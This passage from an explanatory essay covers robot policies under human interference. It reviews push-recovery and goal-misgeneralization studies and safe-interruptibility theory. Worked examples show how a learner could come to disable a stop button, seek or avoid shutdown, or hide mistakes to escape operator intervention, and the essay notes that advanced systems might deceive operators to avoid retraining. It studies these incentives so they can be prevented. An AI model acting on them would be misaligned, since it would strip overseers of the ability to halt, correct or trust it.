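Such a policy still does not recognise people. Like a policy that resists, it responds to a force in the same way whatever the cause. It has learned to yield to sustained, spring-like pulls, so it would probably also yield if its arm caught on an elastic strap.

### What limits the resistance

The simplest limit on resisting a push is motor strength. If the one-dimensional policy can apply an action of at most 1 per step, it can cancel a push of 0.3. A push of 1.5 exceeds that maximum by 0.5 at every step, so the system drifts away for as long as the push lasts.

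A legged robot usually reaches a different limit first, because it can fall over. A 35-kilogram humanoid weighs about 343 newtons. Suppose someone pushes it steadily at a height of 0.8 metres, and it can move its point of support 10 centimetres within its feet. Standing upright, it can balance a push of at most $343 \times 0.1 / 0.8$, or about 43 newtons. If the push is stronger, it has to lean into it or take a step to avoid falling.

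The robot may also have no practice with the kind of force a person's hand applies. *ReLoco* (2026), a method for teaching humanoids to walk and to get up after a fall, simulates random pushes in training. Every 15 to 20 seconds, it abruptly changes the robot's velocity by up to 5 metres per second forwards or backwards and up to 3 sideways. These changes are large enough to knock the robot down, which gives it practice at getting up. But each change is instantaneous, so the robot can recover without interference, whereas a hand that stays on the robot keeps disturbing it while it tries to recover. A hand on the wrist also twists the arm and torso in ways that a change in the whole body's velocity does not.

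Finally, a person can adjust to what the robot does. If she feels it leaning into her hand, she can let go or pull the other way. This makes her more like the opponents that Gleave and colleagues trained to exploit a policy's weaknesses than like a steady wind.

### Short pushes on legged robots

Recent tests of humanoid robots show that learned policies counteract brief shoves well, but less reliably as the force increases. *RecoverFormer* (2026) tested a simulated 35-kilogram robot with pushes to the torso from eight directions, each lasting a tenth of a second. The robot counted as recovered if it never tilted more than 45 degrees and was standing stably again within 10 seconds. It recovered in every episode at forces up to 100 newtons and in more than 68 percent at 250 to 300 newtons, with 200 episodes at each force.

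These forces are larger than the 43 newtons in the calculation above, but their short duration makes them easier to withstand. The speed a push adds depends on its impulse, which is its force multiplied by its duration. A push of 100 newtons for a tenth of a second adds about 0.3 metres per second to a 35-kilogram robot, and 300 newtons for the same time adds about 0.9. The robot can absorb that speed by swaying or stepping after the push has ended. Its tilt peaked within 0.15 seconds and died away within 1.5 seconds.

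In *HAFO*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) simulated a push of 250 newtons for a fifth of a second on the same model of robot, an impulse of 50 newton-seconds. The robot recovered both when pushed sideways and when pushed along its direction of travel. *Booster Lab* (2026) describes a test with a similar impulse on a physical humanoid. The researchers released a 10-kilogram ball from a height of 1.3 metres and estimated that it transferred up to about 50 newton-seconds to the robot, which is roughly all the momentum the ball gains in falling that far. In the examples they show, the robot recovered without falling.

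The response changes with the size of the push. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026), a simulated humanoid absorbed pushes of 50 to 100 newtons with its ankles, moved its hips at 100 to 200 newtons, and took steps at 200 to 300. At 300 newtons and above, it braced itself with its hands before standing up again. The researchers designed the reward around human-like strategies for keeping balance, which is enough to explain this sequence, though a bystander could mistake it for a robot trying harder and harder to defeat her.

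How well a robot withstands a push also depends on the push's direction. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) reports more than 300 pushes to Bolt, a two-legged robot with point feet. Bolt withstood larger impulses from the back and sides than from the front and most of the corners. Someone who tested it only from behind would overestimate how well it copes with a person standing in its way.

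None of these tests needed a person to apply the force. If the source of the force makes no difference, a falling ball can test a brief collision as well as a person's shoulder can, but it is a poor substitute for a person who holds on.

### Holding, pulling and hanging weights

Sustained contact is harder on a robot because the disturbance continues after the first recovery. In *ThorArena* (2026), a benchmark for humanoids under physical load, pushing tasks were the most difficult. Carrying water mainly disturbs the upper body, but pushing exerts a steady horizontal force that threatens the robot's balance. The controller SONIC had the second-highest rate of staying upright but the largest errors in following the intended motion, mostly in the upper body under sustained force. Staying upright and resisting displacement are therefore separate abilities, and a robot may keep its balance while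 a person holding its arm pulls it away from the intended motion.

*What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026) reports a physical counterpart to the offset of $w/k$. The researchers compared two policies that differed only in whether random forces were applied to the robot's hands during training. Each policy had to hold the right arm in a fixed position while the researchers hung increasingly heavy weights from the hand. With 4 kilograms, a pull of about 39 newtons, the elbow moved by 15.5 degrees under the policy trained without hand forces and by 6.6 degrees under the policy trained with them. In the one-dimensional system, the same reduction in offset would require a $k$ about 2.3 times as large. The policy trained with hand forces also held 5 and 6 kilograms.

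The policy trained without hand forces still held the arm steady under a 4-kilogram load, so some resistance didn't depend on training against that kind of load. But training with hand forces more than halved the displacement. If the source of a force makes no difference, a person pulling steadily down on the hand would meet the same resistance as the weights did.

Dong and colleagues developed HAFO partly because learned humanoid controllers often struggle to keep their balance under "human intervention or significant environmental contact" when training hasn't modelled the contact. In the simulator, they used a virtual spring and damper to pull the robot with gradually increasing force at varying points on its body. In simulation, the resulting policy stayed stable even when the robot hung from a rope, and the robot resumed walking when its feet reached the ground. Lifting such a robot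 would therefore not necessarily disable it, but its training had included sustained pulls, which training with only brief pushes leaves out.

*CHIP* (2025) divides recent work on external forces into methods that teach robots to resist them and methods that teach robots to comply. It describes policies trained only to follow a motion as stiff and fragile, so a robot that strongly resists a small pull may not withstand a large one. *CompliantBot*'s tests with constant and spring-like pulls are consistent with this. Its policies yielded further than comparable policies trained without the spring, yet completed more of their tasks under stronger pulls. In snapshots of the walking robot with a spring attached, the spring pulled on the wrist with 5.17 newtons under the ordinary policy and 1.37 under the compliant one. At the torso, the figures were 17.74 and 11.54 newtons. These readings come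 from single moments, so they illustrate the difference but don't establish its average size.

*GentleHumanoid* (2025), another method for training compliance, models guidance by a person separately from contact with a surface. For surfaces, it fixes a virtual spring at the first point of contact. For guidance, it anchors the springs at positions taken from recordings of human movement, so that the pull resembles someone moving the robot's arms into a natural posture. *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) goes further, with a quadruped controller that estimates the force on the robot's body and turns a person's guidance into movement commands. In the one-dimensional system, a push would then shift the target $r$ as well as the position. The researchers tested the estimate by placing a 5-kilogram dumbbell on the robot's back. A hand pressing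 down equally hard would produce the same estimate, so the designer still has to decide which forces count as commands.

### People who interfere with a robot arm

Tests on robot arms come closer to deliberate interference because a person acts during the task, but the arms were not trained with robust adversarial reinforcement learning.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot arms on physical assembly tasks, mostly in one to two and a half hours per task. For most tasks, the policy started from 20 to 30 human demonstrations and then improved by trial and error. A trained classifier rewarded the policy for completing the task, and a person watching could take over with a handheld controller when the policy went wrong. After training, the researchers deliberately interfered. When they forced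 the gripper open while it was holding a car dashboard panel or an object to hand over, the policy grasped the object again and carried on. It also inserted a memory card into a motherboard that someone was moving.

The researchers present these results as examples, without success rates. They attribute the recoveries to the policy's exploration in training, through which it learned, for instance, to let go of a badly held object and try again. Many training attempts would have started with an open gripper next to a loose object, so the policy could recover without detecting that a person had opened the gripper. It would presumably have responded the same way if she had opened the gripper because she wanted the object.

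Yu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Action Residuals*, trained policies to imitate human demonstrations, then froze them and used reinforcement learning to adjust the internal signals that steer their actions. A person disturbed the objects only in the tests, after each attempt had begun. In ten trials per task, the policies placed an orange on a juicer 7 times, flipped a model egg 8 times, opened a box 6 times and put banknotes into a wallet 5 times.

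Five successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 24 to 76 percent, and eight with one of about 49 to 94 percent, so the tasks may not differ at all. The banknotes do suggest a specific limit, because a disturbance can bend them and the demonstrations had not taught the policy to flatten them again. Yu and colleagues say their method can't supply a missing skill of this kind while the original policy stays frozen.

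*Tripwire* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result for an arm that had learned to hang up a mug and a towel by copying 100 demonstrations of each task. Left alone, the arm succeeded in 12 of 20 trials. It succeeded in none of 20 when a person blocked its path, and in 1 of 20 when a person temporarily took the object away. Any contact with the person counted as a failure, so these figures do not show how often the arm pushed against someone and how often it lost track of the task.

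Chen and colleagues also tested policies in simulated kitchens with a person whose actions depended on the robot's progress. For example, she might move a plate just as the gripper approached it. The strongest policy's success rate fell from 61.9 to 20.8 percent, and it touched her in roughly half of episodes. It succeeded in only 7.1 percent of scenes where she moved an object it needed. Success also fell when she was just working nearby, because the robot sometimes ran into her. The robot failed to take the person into account, but these results don't show that it had learned to oppose her.

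To treat people differently from other obstacles, the researchers left the policy unchanged and added a separate system that detects people in camera images and stops the policy when necessary. The real arm then succeeded in 25 of the 40 disturbed trials.

These tests show that a policy can counteract human interference without adversarial training, as long as the interference leaves it in a situation it can already handle. The robot-hand study, which tested pokes that were absent from training, is consistent with this.

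### Reacting to interference and preventing it

In all of these recoveries, the policy responds to something the person has changed. A robot might also act before the person does, for example by keeping its arm out of her reach, but a policy can learn this only under certain training conditions.

To learn to prevent interference, a policy must first be able to observe some sign that it is coming. Walker2D's policy, for instance, can't respond to a person who is still a metre away. The policy's actions must also affect whether the interference happens or how much it matters. In *ReLoco*'s training, random pushes arrive on a schedule that the robot cannot influence, so it may learn to stand in a way that makes any push less harmful, but it cannot learn to avoid being pushed. Lastly, preventing the interference must produce a net gain in return.

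An adversary in RARL meets some of these conditions, because it chooses its forces according to the robot's state. A protagonist can therefore learn to avoid postures in which the adversary could do the most harm, and excessive caution was one of the failures Ma and colleagues observed. Avoiding such postures is a kind of anticipation, and it could make the robot harder for a person to unbalance. But the training includes nothing like a person who approaches, watches and decides whether to reach out. The runners Gleave and colleagues studied met more of the conditions. They could see the blocker, their movements affected whether it reached them, and they earned reward for getting past.

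*GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes human interference in the reward. A person supervises a robot arm and takes over the controls when it goes wrong. The policy receives a reward of 10 for success and a penalty of 1 for the step just before an intervention. On real robots, all other steps carry a penalty of 0.05. Suppose a direct movement leads to an intervention half the time, while a slower one never does but takes four more steps. If we ignore discounting and any effect on success, the direct movement loses an average of 0.5 to intervention penalties and the slower one loses 0.2 to its extra steps, so the policy gets more reward from the slower one. If the direct movement led to an intervention only one time in ten, it would lose an average of 0.1, and the policy would get more reward from the direct movement.

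The method also has the policy propose several actions during training, and a learned model estimates a range of returns for each. The robot takes the action whose lowest estimated returns have the highest average, which favours actions less likely to trigger an intervention.

Zhang and colleagues want the robot to avoid the mistakes that make people intervene. But the penalty depends on the intervention, not the mistake, so a robot could in principle reduce it either by doing the task better or by making its mistakes harder to notice. Interventions are also a noisy signal. When two operators watched 100 videos of failed attempts five times each and marked when they would step in, the timing of more than half of the interventions varied by over a third of a second. *GAINS* does not show that its robots evade people, but unlike training with random pushes, it lets a person's decision to intervene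 affect the return and the robot's behaviour affect that decision.

### Whether a reflex counts as resistance

One may object that "resistance" is the wrong word for most of this behaviour, because resisting someone means recognising what she is trying to do and opposing it. The rule $u = -k(x - r)$ does not do this, and neither does a humanoid that steps to regain its balance. Both respond by reflex and would respond in the same way to a gust of wind, so calling this resistance wrongly suggests a conflict of wills.

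The usual reply is that the effect on the person is the same whether the policy opposes her on purpose or only corrects an error. In either case, she must apply a force of 1 to hold the one-dimensional system 2 units from its target. People also say that a spring resists compression without supposing that it has a purpose. The reply is right for questions of injury, or of whether she is strong enough to move the robot.

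The claim that a robot resists a person's interference like any other force is less convincing once the person changes her approach. A robot with only a balancing reflex will lean into her hand, and she can use that to pull it off balance or guide it to one side. A robot whose training had rewarded it for defeating interference might instead step away, change its grip or act before she touched it. The two robots could exert the same force in a single push test and still behave very differently on her second attempt, so to tell them apart, designers also need to test with people who can watch how the robot responds and try something else.

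## What happens when the goal is changed

A person can try giving a robot a new goal instead of physically forcing it to change its behavior. If the policy receives its goal as an input, she can replace the goal while the policy runs. A Walker2D policy has no such input, because its goal is specified only by the reward used to train it. A policy may also have learned a different goal from the one its designers intended, and may keep pursuing the learned goal when the two require different actions.

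### Policies that take the goal as an input

A goal-conditioned policy chooses its action from the state and a stated goal $g$, so $\pi(a \mid s)$ becomes $\pi(a \mid s, g)$. In Peng and colleagues' puck-pushing task, $g$ was the target position, and the reward also depended on it. The same puck position could give a reward of 0 in one episode and $-1$ in the next, so a policy that ignored $g$ would have failed most of the time.

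Peng and colleagues gave the target only to the memoryless branch of the network, not to the recurrent one, because the target holds no information about the physics. A new target could therefore change the next action without first changing what the memory had stored about the puck or the arm.

During training, when an episode ended with the puck in the wrong place, Peng and colleagues used hindsight experience replay, with a probability of 80 percent, to recalculate the rewards as if the target had been a place the puck did reach. The same movements then counted as a success, which gave the policy more successful examples to learn from and tied success to the stated target rather than to any particular spot on the table.

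For a policy like this, a new goal is a command, and a policy that resists forces well may also respond to commands quickly. Suppose the one-dimensional system is resting at its target and a person moves the target by 1. After one step, the error falls to 0.2 with $k = 0.8$, but only to 0.5 with $k = 0.5$. The stronger correction makes the system both harder to push off its target and faster to reach a new one.

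Memory can delay a policy's response to a new goal if it stores something about the old one. For example, with the target at 10, the version of the rule with $k = 0.5$ that also adds a tenth of every past error moves from 0 to 5 and then to 8.5. If the person then moves the target back to 7, a memoryless policy turns round at once, but this one continues to 9.25 and then to about 9.5 before turning, because the stored errors still push it towards 10. The design of Peng and colleagues makes this less likely because the memory never receives the target, although it does receive the previous action, which partly reflects the old target.

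### Switching goals in mid-movement

Peng and colleagues drew a random target at the start of each episode and kept it fixed until the end. Akkaya and colleagues gave their robot hand more practice at switching goals. The hand received a new random goal once the block was within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the goal orientation, so a single trial could include dozens of switches. Because the goal changed only after a success, neither policy had to abandon a movement halfway through.

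Changing the goal while the hand is turning the block would probably disrupt the policy less than an unfamiliar force would. The goals were random, so the policy had been trained on many combinations of current and desired orientation. The unfamiliar part would be the motion already under way, with the block turning and the fingers placed for the old goal. In the Rubik's cube task, ordinary software gave the policy one flip or quarter turn at a time, so a person could change the remaining moves between steps without creating a new kind of situation for the policy.

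Recent work on humanoid robots comes closer to testing commands that change during movement. *SONIC* (2025) describes a humanoid controller that a person steers with a gamepad. A planner turns the person's commands into a short reference motion, which it recalculates ten times a second and the policy follows. Video clips show smooth transitions between walking, running, sprinting, a stealthy walk and an imitation of an injured walk. In another clip, an operator drops an object weighing about 11 kilograms onto the robot, which keeps its balance and continues its motion. The same policy can evidently counteract an impact and follow a changed command, although the clips don't show how often it fails.

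*Tree Learning* (2026) measured one such change. When its humanoid detected a pursuer, it switched from walking to running, and its centre of mass accelerated from 0.8 to 2.0 metres per second without sudden jumps. The designers had planned for this switch by training the skills so that their physical quantities would match when it happened, so the result is weak evidence about unplanned commands.

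*ProAct* (2026) avoids the hardest switches by changing from one type of movement to another only at a fixed point in the gait cycle. It sends movement instructions to the built-in walking controller of a Unitree G1 humanoid, whose gait repeats every second. The researchers saw no falls in their experiments, but a command that arrives just after the fixed point may have to wait almost a second.

#### Filtering bad commands

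Robustness can hinder a change of goal when the policy is trained to withstand disturbances in its commands. Operators' commands are often noisy, and *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026) trains a policy to interpret and filter them. In tests on the Charleston, a dance included in training, the robot kept moving stably at noise levels of up to 1,500 percent, while other methods tended to amplify the noise and become unstable.

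A filter of this kind has to distinguish an error in the command from a deliberate change. Suppose the one-dimensional policy averages the last four targets it received, which halves the typical size of independent random errors. If a person moves the target by 1, the average moves by only 0.25 at first. With $k = 0.8$, the error after one step is 0.8, compared with 0.2 without averaging. The system still reaches the new target, but more slowly. A learned filter could also favour familiar motions, which a test on a familiar dance cannot reveal. Switching the command to a different dance halfway through, with and without noise, would be a better test.

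### Commands outside the trained range

Giving a policy its goal as an input does not guarantee that it will pursue goals it never saw in training. Suppose the one-dimensional policy was trained with targets between 0 and 10, and a person sets the target to 20. The policy may apply its usual rule and go to 20, or it may treat every target above 10 as 10. Both behaviors earn the same return in training, but in the second case the policy stops at 10 and would counteract any attempt to push it further.

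Physical limits can produce the same behaviour. *HugWBC*, a humanoid controller described in *Physical AI* (2026), takes commands for properties including forward speed, sideways speed, turning, step frequency, foot clearance and body height. At 1 metre per second and two gait cycles per second, the robot has to cover half a metre per cycle. If a person doubles the speed but not the frequency, it has to cover a full metre per cycle, which its legs may be unable to do even if each command is feasible alone.

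*Physical AI*, a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, therefore recommends testing a grid of command combinations to find where one command makes the robot follow another less accurately. If the robot's step frequency stops rising with the commanded frequency, its motors or its contact with the ground may have reached a limit, or the policy may never have learned that part of the range. An observer might interpret either as a refusal. Further tests, such as checking whether the motors are already at full torque, can distinguish these causes.

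### When only the reward contained the goal

The Walker2D policy keeps walking even when its operators no longer want it to. In the one-dimensional example, the equivalent is a policy with a target of 10 built into its rule. A person who wants the system at 0 can push it there, but it returns to 10 once she lets go.

The better adversarial training makes a policy at withstanding forces, the harder it is for a person to impose a new goal on it by force.

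She may have more success altering the sensor readings. If the policy receives $x + 10$ instead of $x$, it will bring the reported position to 10 and the real one to 0, so the false observation serves as a makeshift goal input. This works only when the old and new goals differ by a simple shift, and a policy trained to detect sensor errors from other evidence might correct the shift and return to 10.

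Designers who expect to intervene can instead give the policy an input that signals an intervention and train the policy to use it. The policy in *HugWBC* receives an input that indicates whether another controller is moving the robot's arms. During training, the simulator sometimes replaces the policy's arm commands with sampled ones and suspends the rewards that regulate arm movement, while the legs must still follow their own commands. The policy learns to keep walking while something else controls the arms. Adding such an input to a finished policy would have no useful effect without further training.

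### When the policy learned the wrong goal

A policy may ignore a goal it can see. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which the player starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the trained player generally ran past it to the end of the level.

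Goal misgeneralization occurs when a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Comparing two explanations of a run $\tau$ helps separate it from incompetence. The first, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, is the probability of the run if the policy were pursuing some goal, averaged over many possible goals. The second, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, is its probability if the policy were following some fixed rule without a goal. Misgeneralization requires a low test reward and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. In a test on artificial paths through a grid, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random.

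#### Varied surroundings and a varied goal

The CoinRun player had trained on 100,000 different levels. It learned to cope with new obstacles but not that the coin mattered, because running right and reaching the coin earned the same reward in every level. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the results, and more randomization improved them further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level in training was enough for the player to find coins anywhere.

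Domain randomization that varies mass and friction changes a policy's surroundings, as new obstacles do, but it cannot separate two goals that earn the same reward under every kind of physics. Langosco and colleagues list sufficiently varied training as a precondition for goal misgeneralization, since without it a policy tends to memorise action sequences and fail outright in new conditions. Varied physics may therefore make a policy better at pursuing the wrong goal. The puck-pushing policy was better protected against this because its target changed between episodes.

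The experiments also show how hard it is to tell which goal a policy has learned. The CoinRun player might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the player went through it in all 114 runs that reached it. Yet the critic, a second network that estimates future reward during training, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. The critic and the policy had learned different wrong goals from the same training.

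In another experiment, a simulated mouse learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 runs. Calling this an error assumes the designers cared about shape, which nothing in training had indicated. A third task rewarded the mouse for opening chests with keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the mouse still made detours to collect keys it had no use for.

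Simple success rates can hide the problem. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard player on *CoinRun* levels with the coin at the end. It then collected 59.13 percent of coins when they were placed at random. A player that chose at random between three ways of moving right collected 55.50 percent, because many coins lay along the route. The trained player's small advantage may come from avoiding obstacles. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin behind it.

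Armstrong and colleagues then tested their company's method, which looks at images from the new levels and proposes two possible goals. After a person indicated which was right, the player trained further on that goal and collected 71.70 percent of coins. A version that pursued both goals without human feedback collected 65.42 percent. The method is proprietary and these are its developers' results on one game, but they suggest that very little human feedback can help if it addresses the right ambiguity.

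#### An adversary that looks for the difference

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why ordinary training can leave a mistaken goal uncorrected. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the intended and mistaken goals call for different behaviour in 1 percent of training levels. A policy that pursues the mistaken goal loses at most 0.01 on average. If training only comes within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may produce this policy, which could fail in nearly every level after deployment.

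They tested this in small simulated mazes, using "domain randomization" to mean training on levels drawn from a fixed distribution. In two of three tasks, policies pursued the wrong goal until about 10 percent of the training levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, about 1 percent was enough. The 2 percent that was enough in the original CoinRun experiments is therefore not a general threshold.

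An adversary can find the rare levels that matter, provided it has a suitable objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level $\theta$ and the return the policy gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta) .$$

The mouse gets a return of 0 in a maze where it cannot reach the cheese, and also in a maze where it could but runs to an empty corner instead. An adversary that minimises return, as in RARL, does not distinguish between them, even though the policy learns nothing from the impossible maze. The regret is 0 in the first maze and 1 in the second, so an adversary that maximises regret chooses the second, which exposes the mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy whose worst-case regret is close to the lowest possible cannot misgeneralize badly on the levels the adversary can use.

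Their regret-based methods chose levels that separated the goals more often than chance in most cases, and usually needed fewer of them to learn the right goal. The most capable version succeeded even when only 1 in 100,000 levels separated the goals, but it needed to know the exact best possible return for each level, which is rarely available. With an estimate, it did worse than domain randomization on the keys-and-chests task. When no training level separated the goals, the adversary could help only if it could edit levels to create some that did. An adversary that only pushes the CoinRun player never moves the coin, so no amount of force could reveal that the policy had learned the wrong goal.

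### Retraining

If the policy has no goal input, or has learned the wrong goal, the operators can retrain it. A frozen policy cannot oppose this, because it outputs motor commands, which cannot change the parameters stored on the engineers' computer. For example, the rule $u = -k(x - 10)$ pushes $x$ back toward 10 when someone moves it, but it cannot prevent an engineer from replacing the 10 with 0.

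Retraining can still fail. If the engineers train the CoinRun player further on levels with the coin at the end, running right still earns full reward, so nothing in the data favours a change. They need levels where running right doesn't reach the coin. Retraining can also damage existing skills, as when the simulated runner that learned to beat an unusual blocker became worse against a normal one.

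Some persistence comes from the engineers themselves. *Physical AI* describes training objectives that add a penalty for forgetting old tasks and another for undesirable changes in the parameters. Suppose the one-dimensional policy's built-in target $c$ has to move from 10 to 0, with a penalty of weight $\lambda$ for changing it:

$$\min_c \; c^2 + \lambda\,(c - 10)^2, \quad \text{so} \quad c = \frac{10\lambda}{1 + \lambda} .$$

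Retraining moves the target only to 5 with $\lambda = 1$, and to 2 with $\lambda = 0.25$. The old goal partly survives because the engineers asked for continuity, and they can lower $\lambda$ to reduce it. *Physical AI* also recommends updating policies offline, testing them before deployment and keeping earlier versions in case an update goes wrong.

A policy's behaviour in deployment can affect how it is retrained. *Physical AI* describes a process that records successes, failures and human takeovers, then uses them to choose new training data. A robot that avoids difficult situations will contribute few examples of them, so its next version may be no better at handling them. Ordinary training does not reward the policy for this side effect, because the return counts only rewards earned before the episode ends, and the update comes later.

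To learn to protect its parameters, a policy would need a return that includes what happens after an update, actions that affect whether the update takes place or what it changes, and some observation that an update is likely. A much more capable system might reach the same behaviour without being trained on it directly if it could predict that retraining would interfere with its goal. Langosco and colleagues raise the possibility that advanced systems with the wrong goal might deceive their operators for this kind of reason. Their CoinRun player is a network without memory that turns the current image into a game move, and they did not test whether it could represent its own retraining.

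## Whether a disturbance-trained policy resists being halted

If software replaces a walking robot's motor commands with zeros, or someone cuts the power, the policy cannot prevent the halt, even if it can withstand violent shoves. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a kill switch is easy to install, and that the hard part is training a system that doesn't learn to avoid it.

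A policy can still affect what happens before and after a halt. Once the halt ends, the policy will usually resume its task, because it corrects errors and the halt has left one. It needs no special training to do this, so a person who wants the robot to stay stopped has to keep the override in place. Preventing a halt is harder and, as with a grab, requires a warning sign, actions that can avert it, and training that rewarded such actions.

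RARL and domain randomization in their usual forms don't meet these conditions. Their simulators contain no off switch and no person about to use one, so the policies can't learn about either.

Many locomotion simulators end the episode when the robot falls, which is one kind of stop. The policy then loses the rest of its reward, so it learns to stay upright. If engineers also ended episodes whenever the robot entered a marked zone, the policy would learn to stay out of the zone. Designers usually want this avoidance, but it becomes a problem when a policy can avoid the halt without avoiding the danger that prompts it.

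### A short route and a detour

Suppose a robot can take a short route for a reward of 10 or a detour for a reward of 8. On the short route, a person halts the robot half the time, and a halted run earns a reward of 0. The detour passes a button that disables the halt. Which route the robot learns to take depends on how the learning algorithm counts halted runs.

| How the learner counts halts | Value of short route | Value of detour | Choice |
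|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 10 | 8 | Short route |
| Averages over them | 5 | 8 | Detour |
| Assumes the worst case | 0 | 8 | Detour |

If the probability of a halt is $p$, the averaging learner values the short route at $10(1-p)$ and takes it only when $p$ is below 20 percent. The worst-case learner takes the detour however rare halts are, if its perturbation family includes them. Domain randomization averages over conditions and RARL looks for the worst case, so adding halts to either method's disturbances can teach a policy to press the button. A policy trained without halts learns nothing about them and takes the short route because the reward is higher.

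A learner may also come to seek halts. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) notes that if shutdown means a return of 0, a learner can gain by either preventing or causing it, unless its expected future reward is exactly zero. In the puck-pushing task, every step away from the target gave a reward of −1. Had a halt ended the episode, a policy that could not reach the target in the next 50 steps would have avoided a penalty of 50 points by getting itself halted.

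Designers can change the incentive by rewarding halted runs. If a halted run receives a reward of $h$, the averaging learner's expected reward for the short route is $5 + h/2$, which exceeds 8 when $h$ is above 6. If $h$ is above 10, the learner gets more reward when someone halts it, so it has an incentive to provoke halts. It is indifferent to being halted only when $h = 10$, and in a real task the designer would have to work out the equivalent value for every situation in which a halt might occur.

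### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) formally defines what it means for a learner to be unaffected by interruptions. Its opening example is a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in. Outdoor work then earns an average of 0.5 per step, so the robot has an incentive to stay indoors, even though the designers set a higher reward for carrying because it was the more important job.

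Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own policy, instead of as a feature of its surroundings such as the weather. While interrupted, the robot follows a substitute policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, which might simply stop all movement. Its overall behaviour is then a mixture:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \theta\, I(s)\, \pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta\, I(s)\big)\, \pi(a \mid s) .$$

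Here $\pi$ is the policy being learned, and $I(s)$ is 1 when someone has pressed the stop button and 0 otherwise, though it can also take values in between. The probability that the robot obeys the button is $\theta$, which has to approach 1 as training goes on.

The learner is safely interruptible if, as it trains with interruptions, $\pi$ approaches the policy that would be best if no one ever interrupted the robot again. Such a learner neither avoids nor seeks interruptions. Despite its name, the property doesn't guarantee that stopping the robot is harmless, since a walking robot could be safely interruptible and still fall over every time someone pressed the button.

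The definition concerns systems that learn while people interrupt them. Orseau and Armstrong note that engineers could also satisfy it by training a policy to optimality without interruptions and adding the override afterwards. Engineers usually take a similar approach with robots that learn in simulation and then run with frozen parameters. Halts in deployment don't update the policy, so any tendency to avoid them has to come from the original training or from later retraining on records of the halts.

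Orseau and Armstrong also address the worry that a superintelligent system would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. They prove that even an idealised learner that comes to behave optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate can be made safely interruptible in a weaker, long-run average sense. No one could run such a learner, and the proof shows only that great learning ability doesn't by itself rule out indifference to interruptions.

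### Why the learning rule matters

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that differ in a single term. Both keep an estimate $Q(s, a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and continuing from there. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target made up of the reward just received and the estimated value of the next state $s'$:

$$\text{Q-learning: } \; r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } \; r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{taken}}) .$$

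Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, whether or not the robot takes it. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes, which during an interruption is the one imposed on it. On the short route, going on is worth 10 and standing still until the end is worth 0. Q-learning therefore values entering the corridor at 10, however often someone stops the robot inside, while Sarsa averages the two outcomes to get 5. The detour is worth 8, so Q-learning keeps to the short route and Sarsa learns to press the button.

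Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn the value of one policy while following another, while Sarsa is on-policy and learns the value of the policy it follows. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. During an interruption, the learning target uses an action drawn from the learner's own policy instead of the imposed action.

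The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, and they require the learner to try every action in every state again and again. A stop button that always worked could prevent this, so Orseau and Armstrong let $\theta$ rise only slowly. One schedule that satisfies their proof is $\theta_t = 1 - c/\log t$, with $c$ at most 1. With $c = 1$, the robot would still ignore the button about 7 percent of the time after a million steps. A smaller $c$ makes the button more reliable but gives the learner fewer chances to explore past an interruption. El Mhamdi and colleagues use similar schedules, which they say are designed for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and they add that faster schedules may be enough in practice.

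Most disturbance-trained policies in robotics were trained with neither algorithm. RARL's original experiments used TRPO, and much of the later work uses PPO. Both are policy-gradient methods, which make actions more likely when they have led to high returns. If half the runs through a corridor are halted before earning any reward, those returns enter the update and make the policy less likely to take the corridor. Leike and colleagues therefore list policy gradients with Sarsa as not safely interruptible, though they say a simple change sometimes fixes this. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Leike and colleagues also mention a proposal by Riedl and Harrison to continue an interrupted episode in simulation, so that the learner receives the return it would have had. This should be easiest for policies that already train in a simulator.

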